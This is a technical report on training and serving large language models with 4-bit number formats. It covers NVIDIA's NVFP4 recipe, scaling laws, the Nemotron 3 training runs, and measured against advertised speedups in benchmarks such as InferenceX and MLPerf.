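*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes NVIDIA's recipe for training with 4-bit arithmetic, which the company used again for much larger models in 2026. The software stores the weights in a higher-precision format and converts the inputs of every 4-bit multiplication to 4 bits at each step.

Conversion begins with scaling. The software finds the largest absolute value in the whole tensor and computes

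tensor scale = (6 × 448) ÷ largest value in the tensor

where 6 is the largest FP4 value and 448 the largest E4M3 value. For each block of 16 values, it then divides the block's largest value by 6, multiplies the result by the tensor scale and rounds it to E4M3.

Suppose a tensor's largest value is 3, and the largest value in one of its blocks is 0.12. The tensor scale is 896. The block's ideal scale is 0.02, and 0.02 × 896 = 17.92, which rounds to 18. Dividing by the tensor scale gives 18 ÷ 896, or about 0.0201. Dividing 0.12 by that gives 5.97, which rounds to 6 and converts back to 0.1205. The basic MXFP4 rule returned 0.094 for the same weight. The more accurate method is slower, because the software has to read the tensor from memory once to find its largest value and again to convert it.

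The forward pass groups weights along rows, while the backward pass groups them along columns. With ordinary blocks of 16, the same weight would round to two different values, and the backward pass would compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. NVIDIA therefore gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so that both passes use the same rounded weights. Activations and gradients keep the ordinary blocks.

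To reduce outliers, the software multiplies groups of 16 values by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1/4 or −1/4. If one value in a group is 16 and the rest are zero, the result is sixteen values of 4 or −4, which are easier to represent with a shared scale. The software transforms both inputs to the multiplication the same way, so the transforms cancel in the product. Random sign flips make regular patterns of outliers less likely to remain. NVIDIA applies this step only to the multiplication that computes weight corrections, because it saw no benefit in the other two multiplications.

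Gradients also need a different kind of rounding. A scaled gradient of 2.25 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding turns it into 2 every time, and errors in the same direction accumulate over many steps. Stochastic rounding rounds it to 3 a quarter of the time and to 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.25. But it makes individual errors larger, so weights and activations get ordinary rounding.

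The last step is to exempt the most sensitive layers, which NVIDIA found mostly at the end of the network. It later published a layer-by-layer list in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), its report on a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. This one also replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of earlier text.

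| Part of the model | Format | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers not listed below | NVFP4 | – |
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 | stability at large scale |
| Attention projections | BF16 | accuracy of the few attention layers |
| Projections into and out of the experts' smaller format | BF16 | almost no effect on speed |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | preserves that ability |
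| Mamba output projections | MXFP8 | NVFP4 rounded too many values to zero |
| Embedding layers | BF16 | none given |

### Adoption up to 2025

The only systematic count of training formats predates these large 4-bit runs. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search technical reports and code for signs of the format used. It started with 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and identified the format for 272.

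FP16 and BF16 each gained ground in their first two years, were used in half of new models by about the third, and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was late in this cycle and FP8 was just emerging. Epoch AI projected that FP8 could become the standard by around 2028 if the pattern held, and that 4-bit training might follow later.

The labels look reliable, as the automated method was wrong in 8 of 194 cases checked against labels assigned by hand. The missing 565 models are a bigger problem, because many recent high-profile models came with few technical details. Epoch also found that early adopters of a new format tend to be among the largest models of their year, so the study probably undercounts FP8 in the runs that use the most compute. It also weights all models equally, so a small university model counts as much as one trained on 100,000 chips.

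It is too early to judge the 2028 date, and later evidence is mixed. In December 2025 IFP called FP8 the leading format for training, but in the same appendix it said that 8-bit training was still in early adoption and that most models used 16-bit formats. These statements could both be true if the largest developers were the first to move to 8-bit training.

The projection's assumption that FP8 will be adopted before 4-bit formats looks less certain. NVIDIA trained the smallest Nemotron 3 model, Nano, in 16-bit BF16 on 25 trillion tokens, then trained the next two sizes mainly in 4-bit NVFP4, with only secondary use of 8-bit formats. If other developers do the same, FP8 may never reach the near-universal use that BF16 did.

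### What the scaling laws predicted

In late 2024 the leading theoretical estimate favoured 8 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and fitted a formula to their loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In the formula, coarser numbers have the same effect as a smaller model:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

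loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The three P terms are the number of bits used for weights, activations and the stored values in attention, and each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

Suppose the cost of a run is proportional to N × D × P, which assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed. For a given budget, N × D is then proportional to 1/P, so the best precision is the one with the highest N_eff ÷ (N × P). That ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so the optimum is the same for small and large runs, and it came to about 7 to 8 bits.

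That result depends on the assumed speedup from lower precision and on how Kumar and colleagues rounded. NVIDIA's GB300 runs FP4 at three times its FP8 rate, a larger speedup than the formula assumes. Kumar and colleagues rounded mostly to integers, and only in the forward pass, so their experiments left out the gradient errors that much of NVIDIA's recipe is meant to control. Their models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens.

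Later scaling laws gave different optimal precisions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) fitted floating-point formats instead of integers and put the best trade-off between compute and performance at 4 to 8 bits, with the optimum rising as training runs get larger. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method for both weights and activations, and found that 4 bits did better than every higher precision and slightly better than 3 bits. Better rounding had moved the optimum from about 8 bits to about 4, so these laws reflect the techniques available at the time as much as any limit on precision.

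### From 12 billion to 550 billion parameters

NVIDIA tested its recipe in 2025 by training a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. For most of the run, the NVFP4 version's loss was less than 1% above the FP8 version's. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% at the end, when the learning rate (the size of each correction) was falling. Test scores differed less consistently:

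| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Coding, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

NVIDIA suspected that noisy evaluation explained the lower coding score. The company also removed elements of the recipe one at a time partway through the run, and each removal increased the loss.

The choice of 4-bit format also affected the loss. In a separate test that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If a chip runs MXFP4 at twice its FP8 rate, the extra tokens alone would reduce that advantage to about 1.5 times.

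NVIDIA used NVFP4 on a larger scale to train Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens. Training stayed stable, but NVIDIA found that a growing number of weight corrections were exactly zero, equal to 7% of the parameters by the end. On the smaller Nano model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, because it rounded very small corrections to zero. For Super, NVIDIA tried switching every tensor to MXFP8 from 19 trillion to 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but test accuracy did not, so NVIDIA used the NVFP4 recipe for all of the final model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

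The largest documented run trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA pretrained the model in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, with a loss gap to BF16 below 0.4%.

That gap does not come from a second full run in BF16. NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16, and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. It then compared the loss with that of the NVFP4 run over the same stretch:

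| Start of the BF16 branch | Gap over its first 5 billion tokens | Gap over its last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

A BF16 branch starts from weights trained in NVFP4, so the method can miss damage that builds up over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA argues that in earlier experiments, switching to BF16 brought the loss most of the way back to the high-precision level. But the first two gaps were larger at the end of the branch than at the start, so the branches may not have finished improving. The 0.4% is better read as a low estimate of the gap to a full BF16 run. The 0.03% means little, because both versions were becoming unstable by then.

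For smaller models, there are complete BF16 runs to compare against. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared recipes on 1 trillion tokens. Its improved recipe finished within 1.2% of BF16 on a model with 8 billion parameters and within 0.81% on one with 30 billion. NVIDIA's older recipe, which Ultra used, did worse by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Ultra's reported gap is therefore about a third of the gap the same recipe produced on the 30-billion-parameter model. Larger models may tolerate 4 bits better, but the difference in method could explain some of this.

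Short experiments are a poor guide to whether a 4-bit recipe will work in a full-length training run. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, about six times as long as the longest runs behind the 2024 scaling law. With every layer in 4 bits, their 8-billion-parameter model trained normally at first but diverged (its loss shot up) after 300 billion tokens.

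Ultra's own training diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to having reduced the precision of gradient sums for the output layer from FP32 to BF16, and going back to FP32 fixed it. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not help, which counts against NVFP4 as the immediate cause, though the earlier 4-bit steps could have left the model fragile. NVIDIA restarted from the 15-trillion-token point, began lowering the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

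Some designs may not need the higher-precision layers. In *Dory1.0-4B*, NVIDIA's Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. The design rescales the values in every layer to a standard length, which may keep them in a range that suits FP4. Attention could also move to FP4, at least in part. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) put one of the main attention multiplications into NVFP4 on a 3-billion-parameter model, but used BF16 for the multiplications that come after token scoring because rounding them caused much larger errors. That run lasted only 64 billion tokens, well short of the point where the 8-billion-parameter model failed.

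### 4-bit models trained in wider formats

Developers release many models in 4 bits without having trained them with 4-bit arithmetic. Quantisation means rounding numbers to a shorter format. In quantisation-aware training, software rounds the weights to 4-bit values so that the model learns to work with them, but multiplies those values in a wider format. Kumar and colleagues point out that quantising only the weights in this way saves no compute in training. It does reduce the memory needed to serve the model.

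OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025 with MXFP4 weights, is often cited as an example of FP4 training. According to IFP, some of the training arithmetic used more than 4 bits, so training could use only the FP8 circuits of NVIDIA's chips. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used quantisation-aware training to prepare the expert weights of Kimi K2 Thinking for INT4. It did this in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason.

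DeepSeek-V4 (2026) rounds the expert weights to MXFP4 during training, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication. The conversion is exact as long as the results stay within the range of E4M3, the FP8 format. E4M3 includes every FP4 value, and an MXFP4 scale is a power of two, so applying it changes only the exponent. For example, a value of 1.5 with a scale of 4 becomes exactly 6. DeepSeek could therefore keep its FP8 training software, and an analyst should credit such a run with the chip's FP8 rate.

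Other work uses 4-bit numbers to reduce memory use and network traffic during training. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored activations in FP4 and sent them in FP4 between Hopper GPUs, which have no FP4 circuits. For a model with 671 billion parameters, throughput rose 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per GPU, and peak activation memory fell by 14.8%. The speedup came from moving less data, and the chips still computed at their FP8 and BF16 rates.

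Research on Huawei's Ascend chips can be misread in a similar way. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares two 4-bit formats with BF16 on models of up to 30 billion parameters, but emulates all the 4-bit multiplications in software. This tests whether a model can learn at such low precision but provides no evidence about speed.

The release format is also a poor clue because models trained in 4-bit arithmetic aren't always released in it. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model in NVFP4 but published it in BF16. Dory also spent most of its pretraining in NVFP4, but the later stages ran in BF16, so Fishman and colleagues needed a separate round of training to produce its NVFP4 release. Because of those later stages, Dory used the 4-bit recipe for only 72% of its pretraining tokens. The 4-bit share of the arithmetic is lower still, since the design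 runs many of the later tokens through the middle layers several times.

### Rated and measured speed-ups

NVIDIA rates FP4 at two or three times the speed of FP8 on Blackwell, but the speedup in real training is much smaller. NVIDIA's *GEMM Speedups Across Precisions* measures the matrix multiplications in the linear layers of a 5-billion-parameter model, with and without the time to convert the inputs. The table gives speeds relative to BF16 on the same chip. "Delayed scaling" sets the scale from earlier training steps, which avoids an extra read of each tensor.

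| Format and chip | Rated | Multiplication alone | With conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, B300 | 6 | 3.55 | 2.03 |
| MXFP8, B300 | 2 | – | 1.44 |
| FP8 with delayed scaling, B300 | 2 | – | 1.61 |
| FP8 with delayed scaling, H200 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.69 |

On the B300, conversion takes about 43% of the time in NVFP4. With conversion included, NVFP4 is 1.26 times as fast as the best FP8 method, compared with a rated ratio of 3. The speedup would be larger for larger matrices, because multiplication work grows faster with matrix size than conversion work does. NVIDIA warns that a shorter format can slow training when matrices are small.

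The layers that stay in BF16 cost more time than their number suggests. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter comparison, the NVFP4 run kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, while the FP8 run kept only 3 of 62 blocks, or about 5%. Suppose those percentages are also shares of the operations, every multiplication runs at its dense peak rate, and conversion is free. On a GB300, each trillion operations of the NVFP4 run then takes 0.84 ÷ 15,000 + 0.16 ÷ 2,500 seconds, and the 16% in BF16 accounts for 53% of that time. The same calculation for three chips gives the speed of the NVFP4 run relative to the FP8 run:

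| Chip | Rated FP4 ÷ FP8 | Exempt layers in BF16 | Exempt layers in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.81 |
| GB300 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.39 |
| Rubin | 2 | 1.04 | 2.02 |

The last column assumes that the NVFP4 run moves its exempt layers to FP8 while the FP8 run keeps its 5% in BF16, so Rubin's figure slightly exceeds 2. On Rubin, the original recipe would gain almost nothing over FP8, because BF16 is much slower there than the shorter formats. NVIDIA's guidance already allows MXFP8 for the exempt layers, and developers have a strong reason to use it on Rubin.

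Measurements of whole training steps are rare. In the benchmark described earlier, NVIDIA gained a factor of 1.9 by switching from FP8 on GB200s to NVFP4 on GB300s. The two chips have the same FP8 rate, so this gain is roughly comparable with the two GB300 figures in the table, and it falls between them.

Dory's speedup is at the low end. Fishman and colleagues report that training it in NVFP4 was about 20% faster than in BF16, even with no layers exempt. If its linear layers ran 2.03 times as fast, as in NVIDIA's example, and everything else ran at its old speed, the linear layers would have taken only about a third of the training time in BF16. Dory is a small model with many extra normalisation steps, so larger models should gain more.

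For a developer who cares about final loss, the useful gain from 4-bit training is smaller than the gain in tokens per second, because the model also learns less from each token. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test, closing a one-percentage-point gap in loss between the two 4-bit formats took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.34% would take about 11% more tokens, and closing a gap of 0.81% would take about 28% more, which exceeds the speed Dory gained. The rate comes from one small model and may not apply to others. NVIDIA would object that test scores matter more than loss, and that switching Super to MXFP8 improved only the loss.

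### Evidence from other developers

In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that any AI company had exploited Blackwell's low-precision features at scale. It knew of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run but considered the model small. Industry experts had told IFP that companies were not yet using FP4 to speed up training on Blackwell. IFP expected FP8 to remain the norm for training for the foreseeable future.

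NVIDIA's later work has made the general claim out of date. Judging by active parameters multiplied by tokens, Ultra used roughly nine times as much arithmetic as the 12-billion-parameter run, and 4-bit training clearly works at that scale. The claim about other companies has held up better, because NVIDIA did all the multi-trillion-token NVFP4 runs described above, and it has an interest in selling chips with fast FP4.

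Statements from NVIDIA's customers are much less detailed. In early 2026 NVIDIA quoted a researcher at Cognition, which makes an AI programmer, on "significant latency and throughput gains" from NVFP4 in large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference, so the gains may not involve any 4-bit gradients. Radical Numerics, which builds scientific models, was "highly optimistic" about low-precision pretraining but gave no results.

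The chips that the largest developers use limit which formats they can train in. IFP noted that Google and Anthropic relied on TPUs and Trainium chips that did not support 4-bit training, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta used NVIDIA chips that did. OpenAI, xAI and Meta could have adopted NVFP4 during 2026 without disclosing it, and many of the models missing from Epoch's study may likewise have used FP8.

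The documented runs used a tiny fraction of the available hardware's capacity. Each active parameter takes part in three multiplications and three additions per token, so Ultra's pretraining needed about 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10^24 operations. At the 1,233 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA reached on each GB300 when training DeepSeek-V3, that is about 1.5 million GPU-hours. The 2.5 million Blackwells that NVIDIA had sold by October 2025 could finish it in roughly 35 minutes. The 4-bit share of training therefore depends almost entirely on runs whose formats are secret.

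FP8 is the sensible default when counting training compute on Hopper and later chips, though it overstates the total because BF16 is still common. An allowance for 4-bit training should use measured gains. If a quarter of the training time on GB300s goes to NVFP4 runs, the gain of 1.26 times from the 5-billion-parameter example makes total training work 6.5% higher than if every run used FP8. The benchmark's gain of 1.9 times would make it 22.5% higher, and the rated factor of 3 would make it 50% higher.

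## How much inference uses 4-bit arithmetic

The estimates for training don't apply to inference, because much of inference doesn't depend on how fast a chip multiplies. A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens (short pieces of text) together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory again for each step. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

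Storing weights in 4 bits therefore speeds up decode on almost any chip, including Hopper GPUs, which have no 4-bit circuits. A chip needs native support to gain speed from multiplying in 4 bits, and the gain is limited to work where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

### Batch size and the limits of decode

Servers decode many requests at once, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for every sequence in the batch. In a dense model, where each token uses every weight, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per sequence. A 4-bit weight fills half a byte, so each byte read supports 4 operations per sequence. Counting only weight traffic, arithmetic becomes the limit when the batch reaches

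batch = operations per second ÷ (4 × bytes read per second)

| Chip and arithmetic | Dense peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Batch at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, FP8 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 103 |
| B300, FP8 | 5,000 | 8 | 156 |
| B300, FP4 | 15,000 | 8 | 469 |

The B300 rows use the GB version's ratings. Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters, which needs 35 GB for 4-bit weights or 70 GB for 8-bit ones. The highest possible decode rates, in tokens per second for one chip, are:

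| Batch | H200, 8-bit weights | H200, 4-bit weights, FP8 arithmetic | B300, 4-bit weights, FP8 arithmetic | B300, 4-bit weights, FP4 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| 256 | 14,100 | 14,100 | 35,700 | 58,500 |
| 1,024 | 14,100 | 14,100 | 35,700 | 107,100 |

In a batch of 32 sequences, 4-bit storage doubles the H200's speed, and the B300's FP4 circuits provide no additional speedup. The B300 is still 1.7 times as fast as the H200, but only because its memory is faster. The FP4 circuits provide their full threefold speedup only in batches of more than 469 sequences.

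In practice, chips fall short of these ceilings. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) timed FP8 multiplications of square matrices on an H100. The chip reached 59% of its peak rate with matrices about 4,000 values wide, but only 11% with matrices about 1,000 wide. At the smaller size, Intel's Gaudi 2 was 1.7 times as fast as the H100, despite having less than half its peak rate. Decode mostly multiplies thin matrices, with one row per sequence, so a chip's peak rate is a poor guide to its decode speed in any format.

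### What real models change

A chip has to read each sequence's KV cache as well as the model's weights, and a bigger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache it reads per sequence. If the cache takes 0.1 GB per sequence in the 70-billion-parameter example, decode on the B300 at a batch size of 1,024 is 1.7 times as fast with FP4 arithmetic as with FP8, instead of 3 times. If the cache takes 1 GB, each extra sequence adds 0.125 milliseconds of reading but only 0.028 milliseconds of FP8 arithmetic. Memory is then the limit at every batch size, so FP4 multiplication doesn't speed up decode.

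Model design affects whether decode can use Blackwell's extra FP4 speed. IFP notes that DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache, which might let decode use that speed. DeepSeek later moved to a sparse version that cuts arithmetic as well as memory traffic, and IFP thinks this probably prevents decode from using the extra speed again.

Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches than dense ones to reach the arithmetic limit. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 sends each token to 8 of 385 experts, so in a batch of 64, each expert receives between one and two tokens on average. An H200 would need a batch of about 5,000 to reach the limit in the expert layers, and a B300 using FP4 would need about 23,000.

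Only a large group of chips can serve that many requests together. Operators spread the experts across the group, so each chip reads only a few experts and uses them for requests from the whole group. This requires fast links between chips. A GB200 or GB300 rack connects 72 chips with NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest connection, while an ordinary Hopper server connects 8.

Speculative decoding also makes arithmetic speed matter more. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses in one pass. If it checks four tokens per sequence, the batch limits in the first table fall to a quarter of their values, or 117 for FP4 on the B300. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports one configuration of DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 where a form of this technique cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057.

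FP4 multiplication is most clearly useful in prefill. A single prompt of 8,192 tokens acts like a batch of 8,192 in a dense model's linear layers, far above any of the limits given earlier. As in training, though, FP4 multiplication works only where weights and activations are both in 4 bits, which usually excludes attention. Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so a company could in principle use Blackwells for prefill and keep its Hoppers for decode.

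If FP4 could speed up a share p of the serving time by a factor r, the whole service gets faster by

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ r)

If half of inference time is eligible for 4-bit arithmetic (p = 0.5), the overall speedup is at most 1.33x on a B200, where r is at most 2, and at most 1.5x on a B300, where r is at most 3. If a quarter is eligible, the limits are 1.14x on a B200 and 1.2x on a B300. Large operators don't publish p, so estimates have to rely on benchmarks.

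### The same chip in FP8 and FP4

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures the throughput of open models on many chips at different speeds per user. Speed per user matters because an operator can raise total throughput by batching more requests, which makes each user wait longer.

In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · B200 · Precision Comparison*, FP4 gave 13% to 35% more throughput than FP8 for a dense model. The gain was 57% to 71% for the mixture-of-experts model in its *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B200 · Precision comparison*, and 118% to 279% in its *DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison*. The table has two operating points for each model. Throughput is in tokens per second per chip and includes prompt tokens.

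| Model | Speed per user (tokens per second) | FP8 | FP4 | Ratio | Requests at once, FP8 | Requests at once, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 4,431 | 5,971 | 1.35 | 128 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 139 | 912 | 1,032 | 1.13 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 97 | 6,990 | 11,230 | 1.61 | 36 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 271 | 2,663 | 4,545 | 1.71 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 2,754 | 9,789 | 3.55 | 194 | 653 |
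| DeepSeek-R1 | 198 | 373 | 1,412 | 3.79 | 2 | 60 |

On a B200, FP4 halves the bytes per weight and doubles the peak arithmetic rate, so neither effect alone can more than double the speed. The DeepSeek-R1 ratios are well above two, so something else also changed. SemiAnalysis uses the best available serving setup for each format, and we can see from the numbers of simultaneous requests that the setups were very different.

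Part of the extra gain comes from the smaller size of 4-bit weights. In the second Qwen row, both formats served about four requests at 271 tokens per second each, so total output was roughly the same. Output per chip was higher with FP4, so that version must have run on fewer chips, which it could do because the model takes up less memory. This gain comes from storage rather than arithmetic, so a Hopper server can get it too.

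Comparisons at the edge of a chip's operating range are misleading. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · MI355X · Precision Comparison* lists AMD's MI355X at 4,294 tokens per second per chip in FP4 and 20 in FP8, a gain of about 210-fold, supposedly at 34 tokens per second for each user. It gives the same FP8 figure, with eight requests at once, at 67 and 100 tokens per second per user. But an eight-chip server at that rate produces about 163 tokens per second, or 20 for each of eight users, which is too slow for any of the three speeds. The 210-fold gain therefore compares a working FP4 setup with a single FP8 result measured at a different speed per user.

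SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GB300 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* shows a milder case, with a 720% gain at one speed. When a small change in speed per user changes the ratio sharply, it is a sign that one chip or format is near the limit of its speed range. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · B200 · Precision Comparison* shows FP4 ahead by 67% at its slowest speed and by about 250% at the next.

Some of these pages also call FP4 "267% cheaper", which is impossible. A fall from $0.202 to $0.055 per million tokens is 73%.

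### Storing in 4 bits against multiplying in 4 bits

Comparing 4-bit inference with FP8 mixes the gain from smaller weights with the gain from faster multiplication. Comparing two versions of Kimi is a cleaner test, because both have 4-bit weights. Moonshot AI releases the model with INT4 weights, which the H200 and B200 store in 4 bits but multiply at higher precision. A version converted to NVFP4 can also do the multiplication in 4 bits on Blackwell chips such as the B200.

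SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports tests from May 2026 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The costs are per million tokens:

| Speed per user (tokens per second) | H200, INT4 | B200, INT4 | B200, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $0.413 | $0.343 | $0.140 |
| 50 | $0.511 | $0.477 | $0.177 |
| 70 | $0.660 | $0.655 | $0.244 |
| 90 | $0.996 | $0.927 | $0.347 |

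When the B200 and H200 both use INT4, the B200's higher throughput barely makes up for its higher price. At low speeds per user, its throughput is 1.70 times the H200's, almost exactly the ratio of their memory bandwidths. Switching the B200 to NVFP4 cuts the cost by a further factor of 2.45 to 2.74. Taken at face value, these results make native FP4 the main reason to serve Kimi on a Blackwell chip.

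However, SemiAnalysis ran the NVFP4 version mostly on four chips and the INT4 version always on eight. Splitting a model across more chips adds communication for every token, which lowers output per chip. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the INT4 model takes roughly 500 GB and would fit in the 720 GB of four B200s.

The only fair comparison in the data uses eight chips and four requests for both formats. NVFP4 delivered 532 tokens per second per chip and INT4 delivered 447, a gain of 19%. Native arithmetic should matter least at such a small batch size, and the true gain at ordinary batch sizes is probably between 19% and the headline figure. Measuring it would require an INT4 run on four chips.

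Two other results suggest that FP4 arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B200 · Precision Comparison* found FP4 3.1 to 3.2 times as fast as INT4 with prompts of only about 1,000 tokens. If faster prefill were behind the gain, shorter prompts should have reduced it. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B300 · Precision Comparison*, the B300 produced 1,059 tokens per second in FP4 at 54 tokens per second per user. The B200 produced 1,057 at 55 tokens per second per user, apparently with prompts of the same length, although its FP4 rating is a third lower.

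### MLPerf results

MLPerf, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, requires entries to meet accuracy targets. NVIDIA published these DeepSeek-R1 results from the September 2025 round, in tokens per second per chip. Individual answers have a time limit in the "server" test but not in the "offline" test.

| Test | H200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1,253 | 4,024 | 5,842 |
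| Server | 556 | 2,327 | 2,907 |

MLCommons did not verify the H200 results. Both Blackwell systems used NVFP4 for most weights and have the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has a 50% higher FP4 rating. As expected from the batch limits, it was 45% faster offline, where batches can be huge, and 25% faster in the server test.

The GB300's speedup can't all be attributed to FP4, because it also has 50% more memory and computes attention faster. Patel and colleagues found that the Ultra version of Blackwell was only 1.1 times as fast as the original in FP4, but up to 1.5 times as fast in FP8, where the two have identical ratings. They suspect immature software. The speedup in Rubin's first MLPerf inference results, from September 2026, is also hard to attribute to FP4 alone. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists Rubin as up to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 in the offline scenario, although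 its dense FP4 rating is only 2.3 times as high.

AMD's comparison changes both the chip and the format. On Llama 2 70B, AMD reports 2.7 times as many tokens per second from an MI355X in FP4 as from an MI325X in FP8. In its own comparison of the two chips, Principled Technologies attributes some of the MI355X's lead to the change in precision, partly because smaller weights leave memory for larger batches.

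### Where the 30-fold claim comes from

NVIDIA advertises the GB200 rack as 30 times as fast as Hopper at inference and credits the gain to FP4 and NVLink. The figure is a projection for a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, prompts of 32,768 tokens and a new token every 50 milliseconds. The Hopper baseline is a group of H100 servers connected by InfiniBand, a much slower network than NVLink.

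IFP, which treats the claim as a comparison with the H200, broke it down to judge how much a buyer of H200s would really lose:

| Adjustment | Divide by | IFP's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 2 | AI companies had not yet exploited FP4 arithmetic at scale |
| Networking | 3.5 | H200s could in principle use larger NVLink groups |
| Price | 2.5 | H200s are cheaper, so a buyer can get more of them |

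The factors multiply to 17.5, which reduces the 30-fold lead to an advantage of about 1.7 times per dollar. For slow responses, IFP replaces the factor of 3.5 with 6, because in NVIDIA's own figures the lead shrinks from 30-fold to 5-fold at 4 tokens per second. The product is then 30, which cancels the advantage.

The networking factor is the least reliable. IFP derives it from three sudden drops in NVIDIA's throughput chart as the H200 group grows past 8, 16 and 32 chips. Removing the loss requires NVLink groups much larger than 8 chips. NVIDIA marketed a 256-chip Hopper system in 2023, but IFP says it no longer appears to be for sale, so the factor of 1.7 applies to a cluster that a buyer might have to engineer itself.

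The price factor of 2.5 also looks too high. IFP's own rental prices are $35.40 an hour for an eight-chip B200 server and $22.58 for an H200 server, a ratio of 1.6. SemiAnalysis' cost model gives 1.4. Using those ratios instead leaves an advantage of 2.7 to 3.1.

IFP gives a more useful figure for H200s as NVIDIA sells them. Industry experts told IFP that serving a large mixture-of-experts model at commercial speeds, from 70 to over 200 tokens per second, costs 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s. This range is the experts' judgement, but it fits the corrected breakdown better than the 1.7 figure.

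In 2024, SemiAnalysis criticised NVIDIA's comparison of Blackwell with Hopper for setting a worst case for Hopper against a reasonable case for Blackwell. Two years later, Patel and colleagues at the same firm measured up to 100 times the H100's throughput on a GB300 rack serving DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that NVIDIA had promised too little. The H100 baseline had been optimised with FP8, separate prefill and decode, and experts spread across many chips.

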